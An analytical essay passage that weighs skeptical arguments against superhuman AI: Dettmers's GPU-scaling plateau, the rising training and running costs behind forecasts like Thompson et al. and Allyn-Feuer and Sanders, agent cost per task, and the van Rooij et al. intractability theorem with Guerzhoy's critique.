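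Dettmers combines this with a general rule that steady progress needs exponentially growing resources. As long as chips improved exponentially, developers could sustain that progress at a roughly steady cost. If chips stop improving, the cost has to grow exponentially, and Dettmers concludes that there are "maybe one, maybe two more years of scaling left". Dettmers expects improvements to whole racks of chips to run out in 2026 or 2027, and argues that better software would not help much because the transformer, the network design behind nearly all language models, is already "close to physically optimal".

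Dan Fu, who leads work on low-level GPU software at the cloud company Together AI, wrote a reply a week later, which the company's *Research POV* (2025) summarizes. Fu pointed out that leading training runs often use only about 20% of the arithmetic their chips can do, and that running finished models often uses less than 10%. He also called models a lagging indicator of hardware, because the models then in use had been trained on older chips, and clusters of more than 100,000 new chips had barely begun to contribute.

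Low utilization fits both positions. Chips sit idle largely because they are waiting for data, which is Dettmers's complaint, while Fu sees the idle time as room for improvement through better software. This was still their main difference when they debated in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling* (2026). The possible gain is limited, because going from 20% to full utilization would make training at most five times faster, and no real program reaches full utilization. Fu's figures show that the limit is farther off than Dettmers thinks, but they don't rule out a limit. Fu's point about the lag is a stronger objection to Dettmers, because it means that disappointing models in late 2025 were little evidence about the hardware then being installed.

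The claim about 2018 can be checked by comparing two Nvidia chips at 16-bit precision. According to Nvidia's specifications, the V100, its main AI chip at the time, performs 1.25×10¹⁴ FLOP/s on 300 watts, and the B200, announced in 2024, performs 2.25×10¹⁵ FLOP/s on 1,000 watts. The V100 cost roughly $10,000, and Nvidia's chief executive put the price of the B200's generation at $30,000 to $40,000. The newer chip is 18 times as fast for three or four times the price, so performance per dollar rose about fivefold without using fewer bits per number. Dettmers's list of later features also gets some dates wrong, since Nvidia was selling chips with 16-bit arithmetic and high-bandwidth memory in 2016, and the V100 already had the matrix circuits.

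The same specifications support what Dettmers says about memory. The V100 can fetch 0.9 terabytes per second from its main memory and the B200 can fetch 8, only about nine times as much. To keep the chip busy, a program on the B200 has to do twice as much arithmetic on each byte it fetches as one on the V100. Rubin fetches about 22 terabytes per second, which somewhat narrows the gap between arithmetic and memory speed. Dettmers had named better memory as one of the few improvements still to come, so this gain does not refute the post, though it is larger than one would expect if GPUs "will no longer improve meaningfully".

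### What happened in 2026

Dettmers wrote in December 2025 that Google's latest Gemini model might mark a plateau, with no meaningful improvement after it. Some of the best evidence on this comes from OpenAI, whose chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss in November 2026 (*Perplexity and Intelligence*). In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, before developers train it further to solve problems and follow instructions.

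Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the measure. Given the words "I really like", a model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. The measure is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual next token, averaged over every token in a body of text. A lower number means better prediction. OpenAI measured its models on its own unpublished code, and GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 37%. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 (40%), and the model that began to produce major results in mathematics scored about 0.76 (47%).

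Researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, fitted two straight lines to the 13 models in this record. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), they report that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and then by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast.

Dettmers was right about the recent past, at least at OpenAI. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that pretraining barely improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later, in the same month as Dettmers's post. But Dettmers was wrong to expect the slow progress to continue, because the large improvement started with GPT-5.3, the next model in the series.

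The record rests on a small sample of code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of the measurement. OpenAI also changed how it divides text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The new tokens are longer and therefore harder to predict, so if nobody corrected for the change, the flat years would look flatter than they were. The change came too early to explain the fall in 2026.

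Whether that fall contradicts Dettmers's larger argument depends on what caused it. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem around March 2026, and then applied two years of accumulated research and unused computing power at once. If so, the steep slope is a one-time catch-up, and Dettmers's estimate of one or two remaining years could still be about right.

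Gains from better methods would weaken the argument more than gains from added computation, because Dettmers holds that research on a mature design yields only small refinements. OpenAI's record doesn't show which kind of gain it reflects because, as Raschka notes, it leaves out how much computation each model took. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), published a loss curve that also falls and wrote that better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capability.

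*Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han, helps to separate the possible sources of such gains. Patel and Han trained small models on different combinations of the published methods and public datasets of each year from 2019 to 2025. Newer methods, including changes to the network's design, made training 3.7 times as efficient over the six years, and newer data made it 12 times as efficient. The gain from methods is small enough to be consistent with Dettmers's view that the transformer leaves little to improve. But the gain from data was larger, and an argument about chips and memory doesn't limit how much developers can gain from better data. The experiment covers only small models, and the balance may differ at the frontier.

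Pretraining is also only part of what makes a model capable, which is how models could improve so much even though pretraining did not. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o with o3, an OpenAI model trained to reason at length before answering. The two models had about the same pretraining loss, but o3 scored 149 on a capability index and GPT-4o scored 127, a gap due largely to reinforcement learning.

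The reverse may be happening now. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR did not see the sudden break in the loss reflected in two broad indexes of capability. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how much they gain from writing out a longer answer. Epoch AI found that capabilities accelerated around the time reasoning models arrived, but progress stayed linear on a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools.

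However these disagreements are resolved, little of the predicted plateau remains. Nine months after Dettmers's post, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player has to work out. Dettmers could accept that such systems are useful. By January 2026, Dettmers had spent more than a year building AI agents, and that month published a guide urging readers to automate their own work with them.

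### Dates still to come

Dettmers predicts that scaling will reach its limit between December 2026 and December 2027, and that improvements to racks will reach theirs by the end of 2027. Neither prediction has failed yet. Both will have failed if loss keeps falling and chips keep getting cheaper to use through 2028. A slowdown in 2027 would be harder to interpret, because developers might also slow down if they lacked money or electricity, or if they had agreed to.

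The claim that AGI will never happen has no date, and it depends on a demanding definition of AGI. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said the model likely marked the beginning of AGI, which it defines as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (quoted by Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Dettmers also requires physical work, and expects robots to fall short because physical-world data costs too much to collect. A model that works only through a computer does not meet that standard, however good it is at mathematics.

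Robot data is expensive, which is a reason to expect slow progress, but that could change if robots learned from simulations or from one another's experience. Dettmers's case for "never" requires that no design could do much better than the transformer on any hardware people could build. The post asserts that the transformer is near the physical optimum because it combines nearby and distant information in the simplest way. This reasonably describes why the design works so well, but it doesn't prove that nothing else could work better. The brain suggests that something can, since by Dettmers's own estimate it does 10²¹ operations a second on 20 watts.

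## Will superhuman AI cost too much to build or run?

A machine that physics allows may still cost more than anyone will pay. Skeptics who argue this may mean that superhuman AI would cost too much to train, or too much to run, or that its work would not be worth the price. Any of these could be true without the others. A model that cost $100 billion to train might still be cheap to use, because developers can spread the expense over every later use. Another might be cheap to train but cost thousands of dollars an hour to run, which people might pay to develop a new drug but not to do bookkeeping.

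### The price of halving an error rate

In *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020), Thompson, Greenewald and colleagues tried to work out where rising training costs would lead. Deep learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, means training neural networks with many layers.

The theoretical argument concerns a kind of network in which the number of parameters has to grow in proportion to the number of training examples. The computation needed for training depends on the product of the two, so ten times the data takes a hundred times the computation. Statistical error falls at best with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes at least four times the data and sixteen times the computation. If performance is defined as one divided by the error, computation has to grow at least as fast as the fourth power of performance.

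Thompson and colleagues then examined 1,058 research papers and found that real models did much worse. Their best data came from ImageNet, a benchmark in which a program sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Computation grew as about the ninth power of performance, with a 95% confidence interval for the exponent of 7 to 13.9. At that rate, halving the error takes 512 (2⁹) times as much computation. In a 2022 revision based on 1,527 papers, they raised the exponent to 12.5, which means halving the error takes more than 5,000 times as much computation.

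Both versions project what it would cost to train models with much lower error rates. These are the projections from the power-law fits, rounded to powers of ten:

| Benchmark | Target error | Cost in the 2020 version | Cost in the 2022 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (classifying photographs) | 5% | $10¹¹ | $10⁹ |
| | 1% | $10²⁰ | $10¹⁶ |
| MS COCO (finding objects in photographs) | 30% | $10¹⁵ | $10⁶ |
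| | 10% | $10³⁶ | $10¹⁴ |
| SQuAD 1.1 (answering questions about a text) | 2% | $10⁷ | $10¹² |
| | 1% | $10¹⁰ | $10¹⁵ |
| CoNLL 2003 (picking out names in a text) | 2% | $10³⁵ | $10²² |
| | 1% | $10⁵³ | $10³³ |
| WMT 2014 (translating English into French) | 30% | $10¹⁵ | not given |
| | 10% | $10³⁵ | not given |

The world produces about $10¹⁴ of goods and services a year. Thompson and colleagues called the costs prohibitive and did not expect anyone to reach these targets by spending that much.

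The projections are too unstable to use as forecasts. Between the two versions, the projected cost of 30% error on MS COCO fell from $1,000 trillion to $1 million, mainly because the estimated exponent dropped from about 50 to 16. The 2020 figures for ImageNet match an exponent of about 14, which came from a cruder measure of computation based on the hardware used. With an exponent of 9, reaching 5% error would have cost about $2 billion instead of $100 billion. An exponential curve fitted the 2020 data roughly as well as a power law, and under that curve 1% error on ImageNet would cost $10¹¹².

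Some of the targets were also out of reach for reasons unrelated to cost. In 2021, Curtis Northcutt and colleagues estimated that about 6% of the labels on the images used to test ImageNet models are wrong. A perfect classifier would therefore score an error of about 6%, and a model could get down to 1% only by reproducing most of the mistakes. SQuAD's strictest score requires the exact words of a reference answer, and people who took the test matched them only about 82% of the time. The translation benchmark measures overlap with a reference translation, so good translators would often lose points for choosing different words.

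By 2022 the best ImageNet model had an error of 9%, and the best SQuAD model missed the reference answer about half as often as people did. Progress on the image benchmarks then slowed. In 2023, the best published errors were still about 8% or 9% on ImageNet and 34% on MS COCO, and many researchers had moved on to harder tests. Because so many ImageNet labels are wrong, slow progress there is weak evidence that computation had become too expensive. The slow progress on MS COCO is stronger evidence, because models still had much room to improve.

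### How quickly better methods reduce the bill

Thompson and colleagues wrote that deep learning would need much more efficient methods to keep improving, not that it had to stop. They estimated that three years of better methods on ImageNet had the same effect as a tenfold increase in computation. At that rate, better methods would offset a 512-fold increase in computation in about eight years.

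Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a much faster rate for language models, with the computation needed for a given capability falling about sixfold a year. That would offset a factor of 512 in three and a half years. To compare models that had never taken the same test, they placed 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale, assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty.

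Other estimates are in between or slower. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, cites a 2020 estimate by Hernandez and Brown and a 2022 estimate by Erdil and Besiroglu. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also cites an earlier study, led by Ho, of 231 language models from 2012 to 2023.

| Estimate | Type of model | Time for the computation needed to halve | Time to offset a factor of 512 |
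|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | image classifiers | 16 months | 12 years |
| Thompson and colleagues | image classifiers | 11 months | 8.1 years |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | image classifiers | 9 months | 6.8 years |
| Ho's earlier study | language models | 8.4 months | 6.3 years |
| Ho and colleagues | language models | 4.6 months | 3.5 years |

These rates are uncertain. Erdil and Besiroglu's 95% interval runs from 4 to 25 months, so offsetting a factor of 512 could take from 3 to nearly 19 years.

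There are two good reasons not to apply the sixfold rate to ImageNet. First, the rate covers everything that makes a language model more capable for a given amount of computation, including better training data, which accounted for most of the gain in Patel and Han's experiments. ImageNet's standard training images are fixed, although some of the best models also train on other images. Second, many new methods help only large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) gives an invented example of a design that improves efficiency by a factor of 1.1 in a training run of 10²⁰ FLOP and by a factor of 4 in a run of 10²⁵ FLOP. A rate measured on the largest language models may therefore include gains that would not occur in a small image classifier.

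Even eight years is probably too short for ImageNet. Later models in the sample used better methods as well as more computation, so the ninth power already includes some of the benefit of better methods, and subtracting that benefit again counts it twice. When the 2022 revision separates the two effects, the exponent on computation rises from about 12 to 15.5. Halving the error then takes about 46,000 times as much computation, and a tenfold gain every three years needs 14 years to offset that. Cheaper hardware would cut this to between 10 and 11 years if computation per dollar improves about 1.3 times a year, as *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates.

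For a claim of impossibility, however, the difference between 3 years and 14 matters little, because any steady rate of improvement eventually offsets any fixed factor. A skeptic would need a reason to expect improvement to stop before then. The fourth-power law does not provide one, because better methods can still reduce the computation needed to reach any given error rate, even if the law limits how steeply computation must rise as the error falls. It is also unclear how low the error rate would have to be, and on what benchmark, for an AI to count as superhuman.

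### What developers spend on training

Recent models have needed surprisingly little computation. Most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ FLOP to train, including some that set new performance records, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Kaplan disclosed the figure in the December 2026 post that included Anthropic's loss curve. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) quotes the post as saying that many took "considerably less", and notes a later clarification that the total includes reinforcement learning. A reply to backslashN points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, because the post says only "most".

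In their 2022 revision, Thompson and colleagues projected that reaching 5% error on ImageNet would also take 10²⁶ FLOP. So a general-purpose model that can write software now takes no more computation than they expected for a somewhat more accurate image classifier.

They priced that amount of computation at $1 billion, and it now costs less. At the 20% utilization that Fu described, Nvidia B200s would need about 62 million chip-hours to perform 10²⁶ FLOP at 16-bit precision. If we assume a price of $3 per chip-hour, the total is about $185 million.

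The final training run is a small part of the cost of developing a model, however. Developers also pay for experiments and failed attempts, and Kaplan still calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. His estimate also includes the cost of running models for customers.

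This growth is better evidence for the skeptics than any extrapolation from ImageNet. If Anthropic's bill kept growing fourfold a year, it would reach about $10 trillion a year by late 2030, roughly a third of the US economy. The growth has to slow well before then. Leading developers can keep growing at first by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI used only 20% to 30% of global AI computing in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. After that, they can grow only as fast as the total supply. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) points out that sustaining their growth would then require a faster overall build-out, although annual investment is already approaching $1 trillion.

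If superhuman AI has not arrived by the time spending levels off, progress toward it will probably slow but need not stop. If costs kept falling at the rate Genewein and colleagues estimate, a constant budget would buy about four times as much each year as the year before. But costs might then fall more slowly, because researchers find better methods partly by running experiments on more and more chips.

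### Ten probabilities multiplied together

A model that somebody can afford to train may still be too expensive to use. Running costs play a large part in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023), an essay for an Open Philanthropy contest. Both authors work in AI, Sanders at OpenAI, and they think AGI is possible and even likely. Their low figure is for "transformative AGI", which must do nearly all valuable work, including physical work, on a large scale and at human cost or less. They set the threshold at $25 an hour, so a superhuman machine that cost $1,000 an hour to run would not count.

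"Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely" divides the path to transformative AGI into ten steps and estimates the probability of each by 2043, assuming the earlier steps succeed.

| Step | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Someone invents the algorithms | 60% | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% | 24% |
| Running one costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 3.8% |
| Cheap, capable robots exist in large numbers | 60% | 2.3% |
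| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 1.1% |
| Human regulation doesn't derail progress | 70% | 0.74% |
| AI itself doesn't cause a delay | 90% | 0.67% |
| Wars don't derail progress | 70% | 0.47% |
| Pandemics don't derail progress | 90% | 0.42% |
| Depressions don't derail progress | 95% | 0.40% |

Multiplying the probabilities is valid if every step is necessary and each probability assumes that all the earlier steps succeeded. People find the second condition hard to meet. They tend to estimate each step separately, which makes the product far too low if the steps succeed or fail together.

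Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI progress is equally likely to be fast or slow. Each of ten steps has a 90% chance of success if progress is fast and a 10% chance if it is slow. Each step therefore has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying the ten chances together gives about 0.1%. But if progress is fast, all ten steps succeed with probability 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Since progress has a 50% chance of being fast, the true probability that all ten succeed is about 17%, more than 170 times the product.

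Allyn-Feuer and Sanders knew about this danger. They wrote that a framework with ten factors is "almost fated to produce low odds", but argued that they had conditioned properly. For instance, they assumed that a world on its way to AGI would build chip factories and power plants much faster than the present one. They also pointed out, correctly, that conditioning can lower a probability. They expected AGI to make war and regulation more likely, because it would threaten governments and jobs.

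Some of their numbers still look too low for the situation they describe. By the fourth step, machines have mastered the algorithms, learn faster than people and cost less than $25 an hour. A company could run a million of them to design robots. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put the chance of good robots at 60% at that point, which may be reasonable if the machines arrive in 2042 but seems low if they arrive in 2032.

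The 16% for running costs depends mostly on their estimate of the brain's computation. They put it at 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s and give an 80% chance that AGI needs an amount within four orders of magnitude of that, in either direction. They think 2023 hardware was about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient than a brain and expect it to improve by at most about two. The remaining gap of three means AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed at most about a thousandth of the brain's computation. On a bell curve with the spread they describe, the chance of this is about 17%, close to their figure. If the curve is instead centered on 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, the middle of the range in Carlsmith's report, the chance rises to nearly 80%.

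Anthropic charged $25 per million tokens of output for Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026. If human thought amounts to about 13 tokens a second, which is a rough guess, an hour of it would be about 47,000 tokens and cost $1.17 at that price. Anthropic also charges for the text a model reads, and agents, which are models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own, read a lot. In one Anthropic experiment, agents that did research on AI safety cost about $22 an hour each. Both figures are below $25 an hour.

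These systems can't do everything that transformative AGI would have to do, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders could reply that transformative AGI would need far more computation. But even systems that are much more expensive at first could quickly become affordable. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* reports that the price of a fixed capability has been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. At the slowest of these rates, work that costs $1,000 an hour would cost $25 an hour in less than two years.

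Part of that fall came from cheaper hardware and sellers' pricing decisions. Another part came from spending more on training, because developers can train a small model for longer to get one that is cheaper to run. Running a model becomes roughly ten times cheaper for every 10 to 100 times more computation in training, so a saving made this way can't also be counted as a cut in training costs. Better algorithms alone cut prices by a factor of about 3.2 a year on one science benchmark, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 6.8. At that rate, the fall from $1,000 to $25 takes a little over three years.

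The final probability would be low even if AGI were certain to cost less than $25 an hour, because the other nine steps multiply to only 2.5%. The essay is mainly a forecast that the ten steps will not all happen by 2043, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders give AGI substantially better odds after that date.

### Do long tasks cost more per hour?

The price per token can fall while the cost of finishing a task rises, because harder tasks take more tokens. METR measures an agent's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of work for a skilled person, at which the agent succeeds half the time. Time horizons have grown exponentially for years, but in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025), Toby Ord asked whether part of the growth came from spending more on each task.

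If the length of the tasks that agents can complete and the cost per task both triple each year, agents remain equally competitive with human workers. If the cost grows faster, they become less competitive even as they become more capable. Ord compares such agents to Formula 1 cars, which show what is possible but aren't practical.

Ord used a METR chart that shows how each model's time horizon grows with the budget per task, and divided the spending by the horizon to get an hourly cost. At their most economical, the models cost between $0.40 and $40 an hour, compared with $120 for a human software engineer. They cost much more near the limits of their ability. OpenAI's GPT-5 rose from about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks to $120 on two-hour tasks, and o3 reached $350 an hour on 90-minute tasks. Half of that money went to failed attempts.

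Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The chart covered few models. METR had also estimated the prices of OpenAI's newest models from those of o1, an older and especially expensive model, so the newer models' true costs may have been several times lower.

In METR's data on individual runs, by contrast, the median cost was $1.29 when GPT-5 succeeded at tasks that take people one to two hours. Across successive leading models, successful runs on tasks near each model's time horizon cost about 3% of what a person would have charged, with no upward trend. Even if spending on each task is capped at 1/32 of the human cost, time horizons double about every three months, nearly as fast as with no cap.

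The two results differ because a budget can be much larger than a typical cost. An agent's time horizon comes from a curve fitted to tasks of many lengths, so a few successes on four-hour tasks can raise the horizon from, say, one hour to an hour and a half. The budget must cover the most expensive of those four-hour tasks, but Ord's method divides it by only an hour and a half, which can overstate the typical hourly cost by ten times or more.

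The 3% figure covers only successful runs, and agents may succeed mainly on cheap tasks. It also leaves out the cost of finding out which runs failed. Suppose an agent costs 3% as much as a person and succeeds half the time on two-hour tasks, and a person needs 15 minutes to check each attempt. Each attempt costs 3% of the human cost for the agent and 12.5% for the checking. Each success takes two attempts on average, so it costs 31% of the human cost, most of it for checking.

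Reliability matters even more on long tasks. Suppose an agent's chance of success halves with every additional hour of work, and each attempt costs 3% as much as paying a person to do the task. A five-hour task takes 32 attempts on average and costs nearly as much as the person. A ten-hour task takes 1,024 attempts and costs about 31 times as much. Halving the price of computing would extend the longest affordable task by only one hour. Agents can avoid much of this cost by dividing the work into parts and checking each one, so that they repeat only the parts that failed. Where that isn't possible, long tasks become affordable only when agents become more reliable. The rapid growth of time horizons suggests that agents have been getting more reliable.

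Ord is right that the best performance and the cheapest can differ greatly. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that agents solve harder tasks when testers let them use more computation. The first system to do superhuman work may therefore be very expensive to run. Ord concludes that practical use will lag further and further behind what is possible. This is a claim about timing, and it doesn't imply that the cost will stay too high forever.

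### Who would pay?

The $25 threshold is a reasonable test of whether machines will replace ordinary workers, but superhuman AI could be worth far more. Human wages do not limit the price of work that no person can do. A useful result also only has to be found once. If designing a better battery took $100 million of computing, every manufacturer could then use the design.

So far, investors and customers have been willing to pay a great deal for AI. Epoch AI attributes the rapid growth of OpenAI's and Anthropic's computing power to rapid growth in their revenue and funding. It also estimated in May 2026 that demand for tokens was growing much faster than supply. Such a shortage could keep prices high, but it also means customers want more AI than they can get at current prices.

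Other figures support the skeptics. Radar Digital has reported stagnant revenue at OpenAI and a forecast that the company will burn through $45 billion in cash. Funding reflects investors' hopes, which can change. OpenAI's count of 1.2 billion ChatGPT users has been questioned, and it doesn't show how many would pay the full cost of the service.

Falling prices also make it harder for developers to recover their costs. A company that spends $10 billion on a new model has to earn that back before competitors offer the same capability for much less, and if the price drops ninefold in a year, it may not have long. AI could then be worth far more to its users than it cost to develop and still lose money for its developers. Private investors might stop funding the work before anyone reached superhuman AI, even though the public would have gained from it.

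The most plausible economic obstacle to superhuman AI is that it might not earn back its cost, but that would stop only investors who need a profit. Governments pay for particle accelerators and nuclear weapons without expecting to sell the results. To show that superhuman AI is economically impossible, a skeptic would have to argue that no government would ever pay for it, however cheap computing became.

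## Do proofs about hard problems rule out human-level AI?

Falling prices eventually make any fixed amount of computation affordable, but they help much less when the computation a problem needs grows exponentially with its size. Suppose a driver wants the shortest round trip through a number of cities. There are 181,440 possible routes for 10 cities, about 6×10¹⁶ for 20, and about 7×10⁷⁹ for 60, which is close to the number of atoms in the observable universe. Some methods are much faster than checking every route, but every known method that guarantees the shortest one takes time that grows exponentially with the number of cities in the worst case.

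Computer scientists call a problem tractable if some method solves it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's size, such as its square or cube. The driver's problem is NP-hard, which means a fast method for solving it would also give one for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most experts think no such method exists, a conjecture known as P ≠ NP, but nobody has proved it.

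These results concern the worst case. A problem counts as intractable if every fast method fails on some inputs, even if those inputs hardly ever occur. In SAT, for example, the task is to decide whether a list of conditions such as "A is true, or B is false, or C is true" can all hold at once. SAT is NP-hard, but a fast method always works if each condition mentions only two statements. So a proof that human-level AI is intractable has to show that the inputs it would actually face are hard.

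### The Ingenia theorem

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, present what they describe as a proof that building human-like or human-level AI is "intrinsically computationally intractable". They accept that human thought may be a form of computation, so they don't deny that such a machine is possible in principle. They deny that anyone could find it in a realistic amount of time.

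They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who tries under ideal conditions to train an AI on records of human behavior. The records contain no errors, and the engineer may use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. They call this task AI-by-Learning.

Each record pairs a situation s, written as a string of n bits, with something a person did in it. The distribution D describes how often each pair occurs. Out of the set B of all possible behaviors, a smaller set Bₛ is human-like in situation s. The engineer draws samples from D and has to find a program A, no longer than K bits, for which

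Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n)

In words, the program must choose a human-like behavior more often than random guessing would, by a margin of ε(n). The engineer only has to produce such a program with some probability δ(n). The margin and the probability can both be tiny, as long as they shrink no faster than some fixed power of 1/n. Suppose that in every situation a quarter of the possible behaviors are human-like, that situations are 100 bits long (n = 100), and that the margin is 1/n². The program then has to be right 25.01% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. If no feasible method can achieve even that, human-level AI looks hopeless.

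The proof depends on a second problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. Here each sample is a string x of n bits together with a single bit y, and there is a limit of k bits on the length of programs. One of two things is true:

- Some fast program within the limit predicts y from x every time.
- No program within the limit predicts y with a probability above 1/2 + 1/2^(n^c), where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

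The task is to say which case holds. If n is 10,000 and c is 1/2, the second case means that no short program beats a coin toss by more than about one part in 10³⁰. The two cases are very different but hard to tell apart, because a perfect program may exist and be almost impossible to find. A 1,000-bit program could be any of about 10³⁰¹ strings, far too many to try. In 2022 the computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved that this task is NP-hard.

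Van Rooij and colleagues then argue by contradiction:

1. Suppose that a fast learning method M solves AI-by-Learning.
2. Take any instance of Perfect-vs-Chance. Treat each string x as a situation and the bit y as the human-like behavior, and set K equal to k. There are two possible behaviors and one is right, so guessing succeeds half the time.
3. Run M on samples from this instance to get a program A.
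4. Test A on fresh samples and count how often it predicts y correctly.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 many times and keep the best program. If M succeeds only once in 1,000 runs, for example, there is less than a 0.01% chance that 10,000 runs will all fail.
6. If the best program clearly beats a coin toss, answer that a perfect program exists. Otherwise, answer that no short program does better than chance.

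This answer is almost certain to be right, because M must find a program that beats chance if a perfect one exists, and cannot find one if no short program beats chance. Every step is fast, so M would provide a fast method for Perfect-vs-Chance. Assuming that NP-hard problems have no fast methods, even ones that make random choices, Hirahara's result rules this out, so M cannot exist.

Van Rooij and colleagues conclude from this that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy" that resembles a human mind only superficially. If an AI seems very human-like, they write, "you are not testing it critically enough". They extend this conclusion to single abilities such as language and perception. They also reject the idea of building the abilities one by one and then combining them, because that would be a fast way to build the whole.

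### Human behavior is not an arbitrary distribution

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, objects to the step that feeds instances of Perfect-vs-Chance to M. Van Rooij and colleagues use D for human behavior when they describe the engineer's task, but in the reduction D is whatever distribution the instance has. A method that learns human behavior might fail on that other distribution, and then the reduction doesn't work.

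In their appendix, van Rooij and colleagues require the learning method, M, to learn "regardless of the distribution". The proof is valid with this requirement, but it shows only that no fast method can learn every pattern that a fast program can produce. As Guerzhoy points out, theorists have known roughly this since Leslie Valiant's work in 1984. The proof doesn't show whether human behavior is one of the patterns that a fast method can learn.

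Human behavior is highly structured. Chess players make legal moves, and what people see has regularities, such as edges that form the outlines of objects. Guerzhoy compares the theorem to a claim that a particular SAT puzzle is hard because SAT in general is NP-hard. That puzzle could still be easy, for example if each of its conditions mentions only two statements.

He also shows that the same proof would establish something false. The only fact about human behavior that the proof uses is that a fast program can generate samples of it. If the situations were replaced with the photographs in ImageNet and the behaviors with their labels, the proof would imply that no one can feasibly train a program to classify those photographs, but researchers trained one in 2012.

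Guerzhoy also has a simpler example that doesn't rely on a fixed set of photographs like ImageNet, which van Rooij and colleagues could object to because intractability is about what happens as problems grow. The task is to sort images by whether their average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can learn this from a modest number of examples, however large the images are, but the proof would imply that it is unlearnable too.

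The theorem's low standard also makes its supposed consequences hard to believe. Van Rooij and colleagues say that existing AI systems fail to meet even this standard. But a model that predicts the next token of human-written text is predicting human behavior, and GPT-4 does so far better than chance. Its score on OpenAI's code is equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 40%, while a random guess among its roughly 100,000 tokens would be right about 0.001% of the time.

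### The reply from van Rooij and Guest

Guerzhoy says that both van Rooij and the 2024 paper treat it as important that D is not completely arbitrary, since a fast program must be able to sample from it. If brains are computers, human behavior meets this condition, but so do many things that are nothing like it. For example, a program can quickly compute a cryptographic hash, which turns its input into a code designed to look random. Learning to predict such codes may well be infeasible, but nobody has shown that human behavior resembles them.

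Van Rooij and Guest (2026), in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, repeat the conclusion even more strongly, writing that the Sun will die before machine learning produces AGI. The article's main text doesn't discuss Guerzhoy's critique, although *Computational Brain & Behavior* published both the theorem and the critique.

The article also contains a separate argument. Researchers who analyze formal models of abilities such as reasoning, planning and communication find that each model is either fast but limited to a narrow range of inputs, or general but intractable. This is good evidence that cognitive scientists don't yet know how people do these things. It is weaker evidence about machines, because people reason and plan about many subjects in a reasonable time. If thought is computation, as van Rooij and Guest assume, some method that is fast and general enough exists,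 whether or not anyone has described it.

Their main purpose is to warn psychologists against treating an AI system that imitates people as an explanation of how people think. That warning doesn't depend on the theorem, because a machine could match human behavior perfectly and still work in a completely different way.

### What a valid proof would need

Guerzhoy doesn't say whether a better proof is possible, but he says it would first need a mathematical definition of human behavior. The definition would have to list properties that human behavior has, and the proof would have to show that anything with those properties is hard to learn. A fast program that generates human behavior couldn't serve as the definition, because anyone who had it could run it and would already have human-like AI. Guerzhoy (2026), in *Taxonomizing Arguments for Language Model Skepticism*, finds that most skeptical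 arguments of this type are far from a proof, usually because cognitive science is not advanced enough or because worst-case results do not cover the average case.

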